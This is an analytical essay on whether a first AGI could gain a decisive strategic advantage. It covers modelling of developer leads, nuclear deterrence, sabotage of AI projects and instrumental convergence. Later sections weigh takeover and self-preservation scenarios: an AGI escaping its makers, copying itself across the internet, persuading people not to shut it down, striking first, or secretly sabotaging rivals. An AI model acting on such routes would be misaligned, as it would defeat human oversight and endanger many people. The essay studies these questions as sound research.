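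In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo described a more serious mistake that he had found himself. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the world discovers 100 important ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 300 that nobody else knows, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times faster, the world discovers 1,000 ideas a year, and rivals can discover those 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to hoard 3,000.

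His analogy was two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both reach full speed. This represents the case where every project relies on its own discoveries. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

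The formula 2^(3/T) gives the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's when they have no shared source of acceleration, because it holds the lead at three months while the doubling time, T months, falls. If most of the acceleration comes from something that speeds up both projects at once, the lead shrinks along with T and the ratio barely changes. For example, if the leader's capability goes from doubling every twelve months to doubling every month, while its lead falls from three months to a quarter of a month, it is still only about 1.2 times as capable as its rival.

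Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and told a commenter that the corrected version led to nearly the opposite conclusion. He still thought a decisive advantage was more likely with AI than with earlier technologies, partly because society's ability to spy and leak would not keep pace with AI research. He thought a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to gain one. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not fight its government, because it could gain control of the government through lobbying and activism.

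### A software-driven explosion

Cohen's argument is therefore strongest if most of the acceleration happens inside a single project. This could happen if AIs took over AI research. A company could run many copies of its best model as researchers, use their discoveries to build a better model, and then have that model continue the research. This could begin with software improvements alone, without new chips, and the company would not have to publish any of it.

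Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied this possibility for Forethought in 2025. By Sytsma's account, they found that recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. They thought automating AI research could plausibly make software progress three to six times faster, cutting the doubling time to one to two months. A three-month lead would then give the leader an advantage of 2.8 to 8 times, up from about 1.4 times. That is a large commercial advantage, but far below Christiano's 10,000.

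To get much further ahead, the leader needs progress to keep accelerating. In a simple model, software efficiency S depends on the total research done so far, R, according to S = R^r, so each doubling of R doubles S r times. If AIs do all the research, the amount they do each month is proportional to S, and each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The doublings get shorter and progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows down because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AIs' ability to find them.

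If r = 2 and the first doubling takes two months, the leader completes ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, in 6.6 months. By then, a rival that started three months later has improved about 4.5-fold, so the leader is roughly 227 times ahead. If r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and the leader's advantage shrinks over time even if nobody copies its work.

The advantage may also be brief. If software reaches its limit after those ten doublings, the rival in this example is within a factor of 32 after two more months and draws level after three months. The leader has to do something decisive in that time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that events during such a period would move much faster than human institutions can normally handle, which would make it harder for governments to respond but also for the leader's own staff to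 decide what to do.

The main doubt about the model is whether more capable AIs would produce proportionally more research. AI research requires experiments, which need chips. A million excellent researchers with only enough computing power for a thousand may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. In that case, the company with the most chips may do better than a different company with the best software.

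### Leads that fade and leads that grow

Sytsma's RAND report examines when an early lead in AI fades and when it grows. It introduces the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in which gains in technology, use of AI and investment reinforce each other until the follower can no longer catch up. Such an economic advantage is not the same as control, because the follower might still be able to sabotage the leader's data centers or deter it with nuclear weapons.

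Sytsma models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. In the simplest version, two gaps matter: the gap in the quality of AI technology, Δx, and the gap in how widely each bloc uses AI, Δz. They change at these rates:

rate of change of Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz

rate of change of Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

If λx is negative, the technology gap tends to close by itself as ideas spread. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI still further, as in a software explosion. Sytsma assumes that λz, the equivalent number for the gap in use, is always negative, so that gap tends to close by itself. The other two numbers describe how each gap affects the other. A bloc that uses AI more widely learns from experience how to improve it (β), and a bloc with better AI finds more uses for it (ρ).

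A lead can grow even when both gaps would close on their own (λx and λz both negative), provided β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both gaps erode quickly (λx = λz = −0.2), but the links are very strong (β = ρ = 0.9). The lead grows because 0.81 is greater than 0.04. In another, the gaps erode slightly faster (−0.25) and the links are weak (0.05 and 0.1). The blocs return to parity because 0.005 is less than 0.0625. So premise 1 could be true without an AI that rapidly improves itself, although the lead would then take longer to build.

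The full model adds hardware, which limits how widely a bloc can use AI. A chip shortage slows the leader at first, but it can later protect the leader if the leader spends its extra income on chips and the follower is too poor to match that spending.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. About a fifth ended in convergence. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. In the rest, the lead was growing, but the leader was only about 30% richer on average after twenty years. About 96% of the 100-fold gaps involved a positive λx, and these took about ten years on average to appear.

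These shares are a poor guide to what is likely, and Sytsma warns against reading the results as forecasts. The simulations drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in five-eighths of them better technology reinforced itself by assumption. They also drew β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1, and about 65% of those pairs are strong enough for the lead to grow when hardware is plentiful, even with the fastest erosion the ranges allow. A modeler who expected these links to be weaker would find convergence much more often.

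The upper limit of 0.5 for λx also depends on a guess about how much of the speed-up stays with the leader after imitation, which is the point in dispute. Sytsma derived the limit from Eth and Davidson's estimates by assuming that half of software progress matters for the overall quality of technology and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the limit would be about 0.1.

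The results about timing seem less dependent on these ranges. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader is five times richer before restricting the leader's access to chips and its ability to expand. These restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in only 3% to 12% of cases where technology reinforced itself, depending on how strict they were, and in 30% to 93% of cases where it did not. A self-reinforcing lead is therefore hard to reverse once it is large, which supports Cohen. But a process that takes ten years gives rivals much longer to respond than the three months in Yudkowsky's scenario.

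### How far apart the developers are in late 2026

Nobody can observe a takeoff yet, so the best available guide to the first AGI's initial lead is the size of the gaps between today's developers. The gaps between the top developers are small. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Eight days after Anthropic released that model, Epoch AI wrote in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied it.

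One developer can be clearly ahead of another at work that matters even when the two appear level on standard tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both averaged 65%. By the November comparison, Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on such tasks, despite the tie on the index.

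Leads at the top have also been getting shorter, at least by one measure. According to the July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has had the longest run of any model in first place on the index. No later model has matched it, despite enormous growth in AI investment since then. This is roughly what Kokotajlo's correction predicts if every developer speeds up together, though a developer can also hold first place with a series of models.

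The gap to the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, is larger. Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. China also has much less hardware. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If hardware limits research, this difference could widen the gap during a takeoff, as in Sytsma's model, but it would not help one American company get ahead of another.

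Distillation, by contrast, helps followers catch up. By training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a follower can gain some of the leader's abilities without repeating all of its research. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A leader could prevent most distillation by keeping its best model private, but would then lose the income from selling access to it.

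Developers keep some of their strongest models private, at least for a time, so public scores may understate a lead. The little evidence on private models does not suggest that any developer is far ahead either. In October 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* dates its model's core discovery to October 16, and OpenAI released its result on October 26. Two companies that reach the same major result in the same month are probably not far apart in mathematics, though one could be well ahead in AI research.

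These small gaps would matter much more if one company automated AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested how close that is by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

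The test covered a single invention, and AI can contribute a lot to research without inventing new methods on its own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models were quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. The first company whose models pass a test like Owen and Bye's would have good reason to keep them private. If it did, its rivals might not learn that takeoff had begun until after the months in which they could have caught up.

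## Whether a lead in capability would give control over armed rivals

Cohen's second premise is that a large lead gives the first AGI control over all its rivals. The United States and China, the leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons. Even a project that is far ahead would therefore have to use its lead to gain power over a government that can destroy cities.

Either a state using an AGI or an AGI acting for itself might try to gain control over armed rivals. A state has an army, taxpayers and territory, but also cities and data centers that enemies can attack. An AGI acting for itself starts with no army or territory, though it may be able to hide and copy itself. Cohen's prediction was about what the AGI itself would do. Most writing on AI and strategy is about states, so its arguments are relevant to the premise only if they also hold for an AGI acting for itself.

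### From better AI to victory

In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn writes that a country seeking victory through AI has to develop better AI, deploy it, gain a specific competitive advantage from it, and have a plan for turning that advantage into victory despite its opponents' efforts. It can fail at any of these four steps. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some uses, but in others to give only a substantial or negligible advantage, or even to be counterproductive. Bottlenecks outside AI and opponents' countermeasures limit the number of decisive cases, and a lead in AI may be too small and brief to produce many.

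Lohn calls such a plan a "theory of victory". One kind is dominance, in which a stronger competitor imposes its will on a weaker one that can do little to resist. Another is denial, which only prevents opponents from achieving their goals. A gatekeeper AGI would need denial rather than dominance, because it only stops challengers.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a country that built AGI would not automatically dominate others. It would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this might prove unworkable. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Some of these could reduce the leading country's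 power. Like nearly all writing on this question, the report relies on what CNAS calls "informed speculation".

### Four routes to control

The first route is military technology. A superintelligence could design better weapons and plan better campaigns, but somebody has to build the weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for drone swarms needs factories and production processes. An army then has to reorganize itself to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and knowledge that the AGI lacks. Major weapons often take ten years or more to develop. Even if AGI made development ten times faster, a ten-year project would take a year, four times the gap in Yudkowsky's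 scenario.

Cyber weapons can be built faster than physical ones because software needs no factory. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure because it often runs on old software that its owners cannot easily update. One of their examples of "subnuclear dominance", in which one state can subdue others without disrupting nuclear deterrence, is an AI-enabled attack that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. They distinguish this from a "strategic monopoly", which would upset the nuclear balance and let one state impose its will on rivals.

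Even to gain dominance below the nuclear level, the attacker would have to overcome systems that have no connection to outside networks, and finish before the victim repaired the damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that there have been few very damaging cyberattacks even in wars involving leading cyber powers. Those attacks were the work of human hackers, so their record is weak evidence about a superintelligence. More generally, the attacker cannot rehearse against the real target and may not know whether its access still works.

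Economic growth is probably the slowest route, since even the self-reinforcing leads in Sytsma's simulations took about ten years to become overwhelming. A rich country can buy allies and make others depend on its products, but wealth does not let it invade a nuclear power safely.

An AGI that could win over rival governments' leaders or publics would not have to defeat their armies, and persuasion needs neither factories nor money. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites research from that year in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. But changing someone's opinion in an experiment is much easier than getting a hostile government, which would have its own advisers and AIs, to surrender its AI program. Fearon considers it fanciful that an AGI could get huge majorities to believe whatever it wanted, and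 he expects AI propaganda mainly to make people more divided and less trusting. He concedes that he does not know what anyone could do about an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail national leaders.

An AGI could also gain influence more slowly, as a country came to depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies and armies might hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refused would fall behind. Each step would seem sensible, but eventually nobody could switch the AI off without ruining the economy or leaving the country defenseless. An AGI could gain control of its own country this way without seizing anything, but it could hardly do the same to a rival unless that rival had chosen to rely on a foreign AI.

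### What it would take to overcome nuclear retaliation

Nuclear retaliation is the hardest obstacle on any of these routes. A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's attack and be used to retaliate. States protect these weapons by putting them on submarines, mobile trucks and bombers that can stay in the air, and in hidden or deeply buried stores.

Fearon follows the economist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it cannot safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make it give up its nuclear program. Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match,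 which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defense. Suppose the enemy has 100 weapons in separate places, and a first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.99% chance against each weapon. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), even a low probability that one weapon survives might deter the attack.

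The chances might not be independent. One flaw in the enemy's command system could disable many weapons at once, so a cyberattack seems more promising than destroying the weapons one by one. But Fearon expects that a cyberattack would disable communications only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy restored contact with its forces. States can also isolate their command systems more thoroughly and give commanders printed codes.

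Missile defense faces a different problem, because the opponent can choose how to attack. The opponent can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs by some other means. The defender must prepare for all of these and cannot test the whole system under realistic conditions.

### Why analysts disagree about AI and second strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might make the oceans "transparent", revealing submarines, and might also find mobile launchers. AI could combine data from many sensors and notice patterns that people miss. Fearon relies partly on work by Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining the data well enough for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, however intelligent the attacker is. Progress in AI also helps the defender, who can use it to design decoys and other deceptions.

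AI could protect a country's ability to retaliate in other ways. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses automated systems, such as the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, which can help ensure retaliation after an attack has crippled a country's command system. AI might also make early warning more accurate, so that a real attack is less likely to go unnoticed. But a more capable AI might deceive or take over an AI that helps control nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues note extensive evidence that today's leading systems are vulnerable to manipulation.

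Much of the disagreement is about timing. Fearon accepts that if one state's forces stayed the same, AGI could improve another state's chances in a first strike. He expects the threatened state to respond by hiding its weapons better or deploying them differently. His argument is convincing if AGI improves over decades, but a state may not be able to redesign its forces in a takeoff of a few months. But the attacker would have to build its sensors and weapons in the same few months, while the defender's submarines are already at sea.

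The analysts also disagree about how much anyone can say about a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether one could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection and answers that no useful discussion is possible if people may imagine any ability. He looks for limits that do not depend on intelligence. For example, if a general secretly tosses a coin to choose between two plans, an AGI without access to the coin cannot predict the choice. It also cannot calculate a reliable probability of success for a unique operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test.

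The limits Fearon describes are a stronger argument against a first strike than against control in general. An AGI might find a way to win without a first strike, just as humans gained control over gorillas without being physically stronger. Still, an aligned AGI that could not be confident of disarming its opponent would have a strong reason not to try, because a failed attempt could kill millions of people.

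### Superiority over an AI one step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a superintelligence should be compared with the rivals it would actually face, rather than with today's armies and computer systems, as people often do. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. Progress may be continuous enough that no single step is decisive. An AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but have only a modest advantage over a rival at level 29. Advocates of racing to AGI seem to assume instead that some level N gives a decisive strategic advantage over everybody below it, including a rival at level N − 1.

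In cyberwarfare, the rival's AI could find and repair most of the flaws that the leader's AI would use. It could also warn its government about manipulation. In conventional war, numbers might matter more than a small difference in quality. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics would delay their production.

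The argument shows that the AGI's lead has to be measured against the second-best AI. It does not refute premise 2, because that premise grants the AGI a large lead. The argument would fail if one step in capability unlocked an ability that an AI at the previous level could not counter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the matter an open question and conclude only that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing assume.

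### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024, an advisory commission recommended that the US Congress fund a project modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responded that the two assumptions behind such a race also make it extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would require it to improve very rapidly and undermine nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence could do. The paper accepts both assumptions to see what follows, without defending either.

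If both are true, a state that sees its rival approaching superintelligence faces a threat to its survival. It would have reason to attack the project first, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped would not lead to full nuclear war. The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand the danger, but then it would have had no need to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but the energy, buildings and chips would be difficult to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spare time for safety. Espionage creates a similar dilemma, because a rival that can steal the leader's work may keep up, but preventing the theft gives that rival more reason to attack.

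Two other dangers remain even if the leader avoids war. Losing control of an AI that could defeat the armies of major powers would be terrible, and the rapid progress needed to produce it would leave little time to make it safe. If people kept control, the few who commanded it could also dominate their own country, which might end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Each side prefers that both hold back, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. They illustrate this with the following payoffs:

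| What the states do | Payoff to state A | Payoff to state B |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Only A races | 2 | 0 |
| Only B races | 0 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it races, so holding back is better if p is above 1/9. The threshold is this low because the payoffs assume that winning a race is much worse for A than nobody racing (2 rather than 10). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use different illustrative numbers, in which a state gets 3 whether both hold back or it alone races. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but with their numbers a state that races never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if its rival races. The case for restraint depends on winning alone being clearly worse than nobody racing.

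Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring control, so the trap is not evidence that it would fail to. The trap is relevant to Cohen because the better a state's prospects of control, the stronger its rivals' reasons to attack before it gains control. The danger of losing control of the AI matters less here, since Cohen's opening claim assumed an aligned AI. Alignment would not prevent an attack, though, because a foreign government may not believe the AI is aligned or may not share the values it is aligned with.

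### Threats to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose making such attacks the basis of a stable balance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other. Under their proposal, a state does not try to gain control of the world through AI because it expects its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They think the major powers are already in this situation, whether or not those powers have recognized it.

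A rival would begin with espionage and might then escalate to covert sabotage of the AI's training. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, then physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Defending against all of this would be hard. Hendrycks and colleagues say that data centers above ground cannot currently be protected from hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

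*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes Schelling's conditions for deterrence. The threat must be clear and credible and affect something the adversary values. The adversary must also believe that it will be safe if it complies. Threats against AI projects could fail to meet several of these conditions.

One difficulty is that a state might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive in a single event and that its arrival may not be observable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make dangerous AI without huge data centers. They therefore expect deterrence to slow progress for a while, but not to stop it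 permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues also think the standoff is temporary.

It is also unclear where the red line would be. No event as recognizable as a nuclear explosion separates an ordinary training run from a bid for world control. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, including some by AIs that would protect a project's secrets by reporting only whether it followed the rules. They also want states to agree in advance on what each step of the ladder means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the threat would work only if the important decision-makers in every country believed it, and that the red line would have to keep moving as AI improved.

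The third objection is escalation. A company with very capable AI could use it to repair flaws in its software and watch for saboteurs. If these defenses became good enough, rivals could stop the project only with missiles. A state that mistakenly thought an enemy was training a superintelligence in a particular data center might then start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they rely less on missiles, and to build large data centers far from cities so that any strike kills fewer people. These measures reduce the danger only if cyberattacks remain effective.

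### Would states start a preventive war?

The protection these threats offer depends on whether a state would carry them out. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that one would. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. An attack might not eliminate the rival's program. And it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

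Some historical cases support these doubts. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to expect an attack. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent an unfavorable change in the balance of power. A state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The AI race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Even groundless fears of a first strike could make governments quicker to use their weapons in a crisis.

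The American think tank CNAS already recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. A leader should therefore expect rivals to interfere, although espionage and sabotage seem much more likely than war.

However, the same methods could help the leader. If AI projects are as easy to disable as Hendrycks and colleagues think, a state with much better cyber capabilities could disable its rivals' projects while protecting its own, without destroying any nuclear weapons. A rival could threaten nuclear war in response, but it would have to identify the attacker and decide that an AI project was worth the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for other reasons, which makes sabotage easier to disguise. Such sabotage would be denial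 in Lohn's sense, and is the most plausible way for a large lead to stop challengers without conquest. But a rival that discovered it could move its work offline, disperse it or retaliate.

### An AGI acting for itself

Fearon writes that he has no considered view on AIs that act as threats in their own right, and his argument would need changes to apply to them. Nuclear deterrence requires a target for retaliation, such as an enemy's cities, whose locations a government knows. An AGI with copies in many countries has no capital to strike, and bombing every data center that might contain a copy would ruin the attacker's own economy.

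An early AGI would depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. A nuclear war would destroy much of this, so the AGI would have reasons to avoid one at least until it had its own industry. An aligned AGI would also care about the people who would die, so it might be easier to deter than a ruthless government.

An AGI that could copy itself would be hard to remove. Rendall and colleagues expect that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people not to switch it off. It could also gain bargaining power by breaking into critical systems or stealing secrets. However, an advanced AI may have fewer places to hide than a computer virus. Hendrycks and colleagues note that most AI computing power is in large data centers. If the AGI needs thousands of advanced chips to think at full speed, its hidden copies may survive but do little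 until they obtain more hardware. Threats to disable a project therefore remain effective while the AGI is confined to a few known sites, but become much weaker once copies have escaped and can run on common machines.

The argument about an AI one step behind still applies fully, since it compares two AIs' capabilities regardless of who commands them. The delays in building weapons also apply, and would be longer for an AGI that starts without factories. It could wait and gather resources quietly, but in Yudkowsky's scenario the next AGI arrives after only three months. It could save time by acting through a government that already has an army. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might offer its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Such an AGI would resemble Cortés, who relied on local allies, but it would also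 be arming people who might turn against it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rapid takeoff might not give any state a decisive advantage, because the state could lose control of its AI. But Cohen's premise is about an AGI acting for itself, and escaping its makers' control is part of how such an AGI would gain power. Loss of control can therefore make domination by an AGI more likely, even as it makes domination by a state less likely.

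Humans might try to shut an AGI down because they expect it to take over, and the AGI might act first because it expects them to try. Rendall and colleagues note that both sides could have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. An aligned AGI would also face this problem if people could not verify its intentions. It might explain itself, submit to inspection and let its makers restrain it, but each step would give governments more time to build a rival. If it secretly sabotaged every other project instead, anyone who found out would have good reason to think it was not aligned.

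## Whether it would stop every challenger, and for how long

Cohen's third premise is that if the first AGI gets far ahead and its lead gives it control over all its rivals, it would stop every challenger permanently. It would have to want to stop all of them, and keep wanting to and succeeding for as long as anyone could build a challenger.

### Why an AGI might want no rivals

The usual argument that the first AGI would try to stop challengers is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. Someone who hopes to cure a disease and someone who hopes to win an election both benefit from staying alive and having money. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals intact, improve their abilities and acquire resources.

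A rival AGI could interfere with all of these. It might destroy the first AGI, rewrite its goals or take resources it could have used. Even a peaceful rival is a competitor if the first AGI's goal is open-ended. For example, if the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, any matter the rival uses for something else is matter the first AGI can't make into paperclips.

The United States also had reasons to prevent a rival after 1945, but did not use its nuclear monopoly to do so. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI might act differently. One is that an AI might value resources in proportion to their quantity, which people and states rarely do. Few people would bet everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and few states would risk all their territory for a small chance of gaining much more.

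For example, suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed 10% of all resources and a gamble with equal chances of getting everything or nothing. If its utility equals its share, the sure option is worth 0.1 and the gamble 0.5, so it gambles. If it is fully satisfied by any share of at least 5%, the sure option is worth 1 and the gamble is still worth 0.5, so it declines. Even if the first agent were mildly risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its share, the sure option would be worth about 0.32, and it would still gamble.

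Bostrom's other reasons concern how people make decisions. Human leaders may refuse to do certain things on moral grounds, whatever the benefits. They may also hesitate because they cannot predict the results of an unprecedented and irreversible act. A leader who wants to seize power also needs help from officers and officials, who may refuse, leak the plan or seize power themselves. An AI might have no such moral limits, might predict the results better, and could rely on copies of itself instead of other people.

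These are reasons to think an AI might be bolder than a government, but Cohen's premise may not require much boldness. The satisfied agent declines the gamble because it could lose the share it already has, but a challenger could also take that share. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of falling below 5% if it leaves a rival project alone, and only a 0.1% chance if it stops the project. Stopping the project then has the higher expected utility, 0.999 rather than 0.98. An easily satisfied agent therefore still has a motive to defend its share, even though it has no motive for conquest. Since premise 3 grants that the AGI already has control, stopping a rival may well be the cautious choice.

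### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence supports predictions like Cohen's. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes the claim that resources and power would be useful to an AI from the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Gallow argues that the reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with far fewer drawbacks assumes knowledge of the AI's desires, since a drawback is something an agent does not want. The argument for instrumental convergence was supposed to work without that knowledge.

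Arguments of this kind also need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks whether the existing accounts can support such arguments.

Gallow tests the second claim on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. Each way the world could turn out gets a score for how well it satisfies Sia. The scores are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to be above that average as below it by any given amount. In a single decision with no later choices, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts, such as stopping a rival or leaving it alone.

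This result leaves out the main reason for stopping a rival, which is to be in a better position later. When Gallow adds later choices, some biases appear. In one game, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, each equally likely to be Sia's favorite, Sia takes the first only if it is the favorite, so there is a 90% chance that Sia waits. In general, Gallow finds that Sia tends to make choices that allow more choices later, leave less to chance and preserve its desires, but finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

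Gallow also shows that keeping choices open is different from staying safe. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. Roulette carries a one-in-six chance of death, and if Sia survives, it faces the same decision again. Because roulette can lead to many more choices, Sia is more likely to prefer it if its desires are random, other things being equal. A world without other thinking agents might also contain fewer choices, because such agents force each other to make decisions.

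But the number of later choices is a poor measure of what an AGI could lose to a challenger. A prisoner may face many choices, none of which matters much. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, instead measures power by the range of results an agent can bring about, including results it can only make more or less likely. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first allows everything the second does and more, and is almost certain to choose it if it extends the agent's range in every direction. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, since a destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, while a surviving one can usually still choose to do nothing.

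Tarsney and Gallow reach different results partly because they describe the agent's choices differently. Tarsney's agent does not care which route it takes to an outcome, but Gallow's agent, Sia, may. For example, Sia might want to calculate digits of pi and dislike interrupting the work to deal with a rival. If we know nothing about an AI's desires, Gallow is right to allow for this. But AIs built to achieve results in the world will probably care more about those results than about most of the steps that lead to them, and in that case Tarsney's model is the better guide.

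### When power is most attractive

Tarsney also proves that nobody can rank every pair of options by power in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Which option is more useful depends on the agent's goals. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally does better with the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3.

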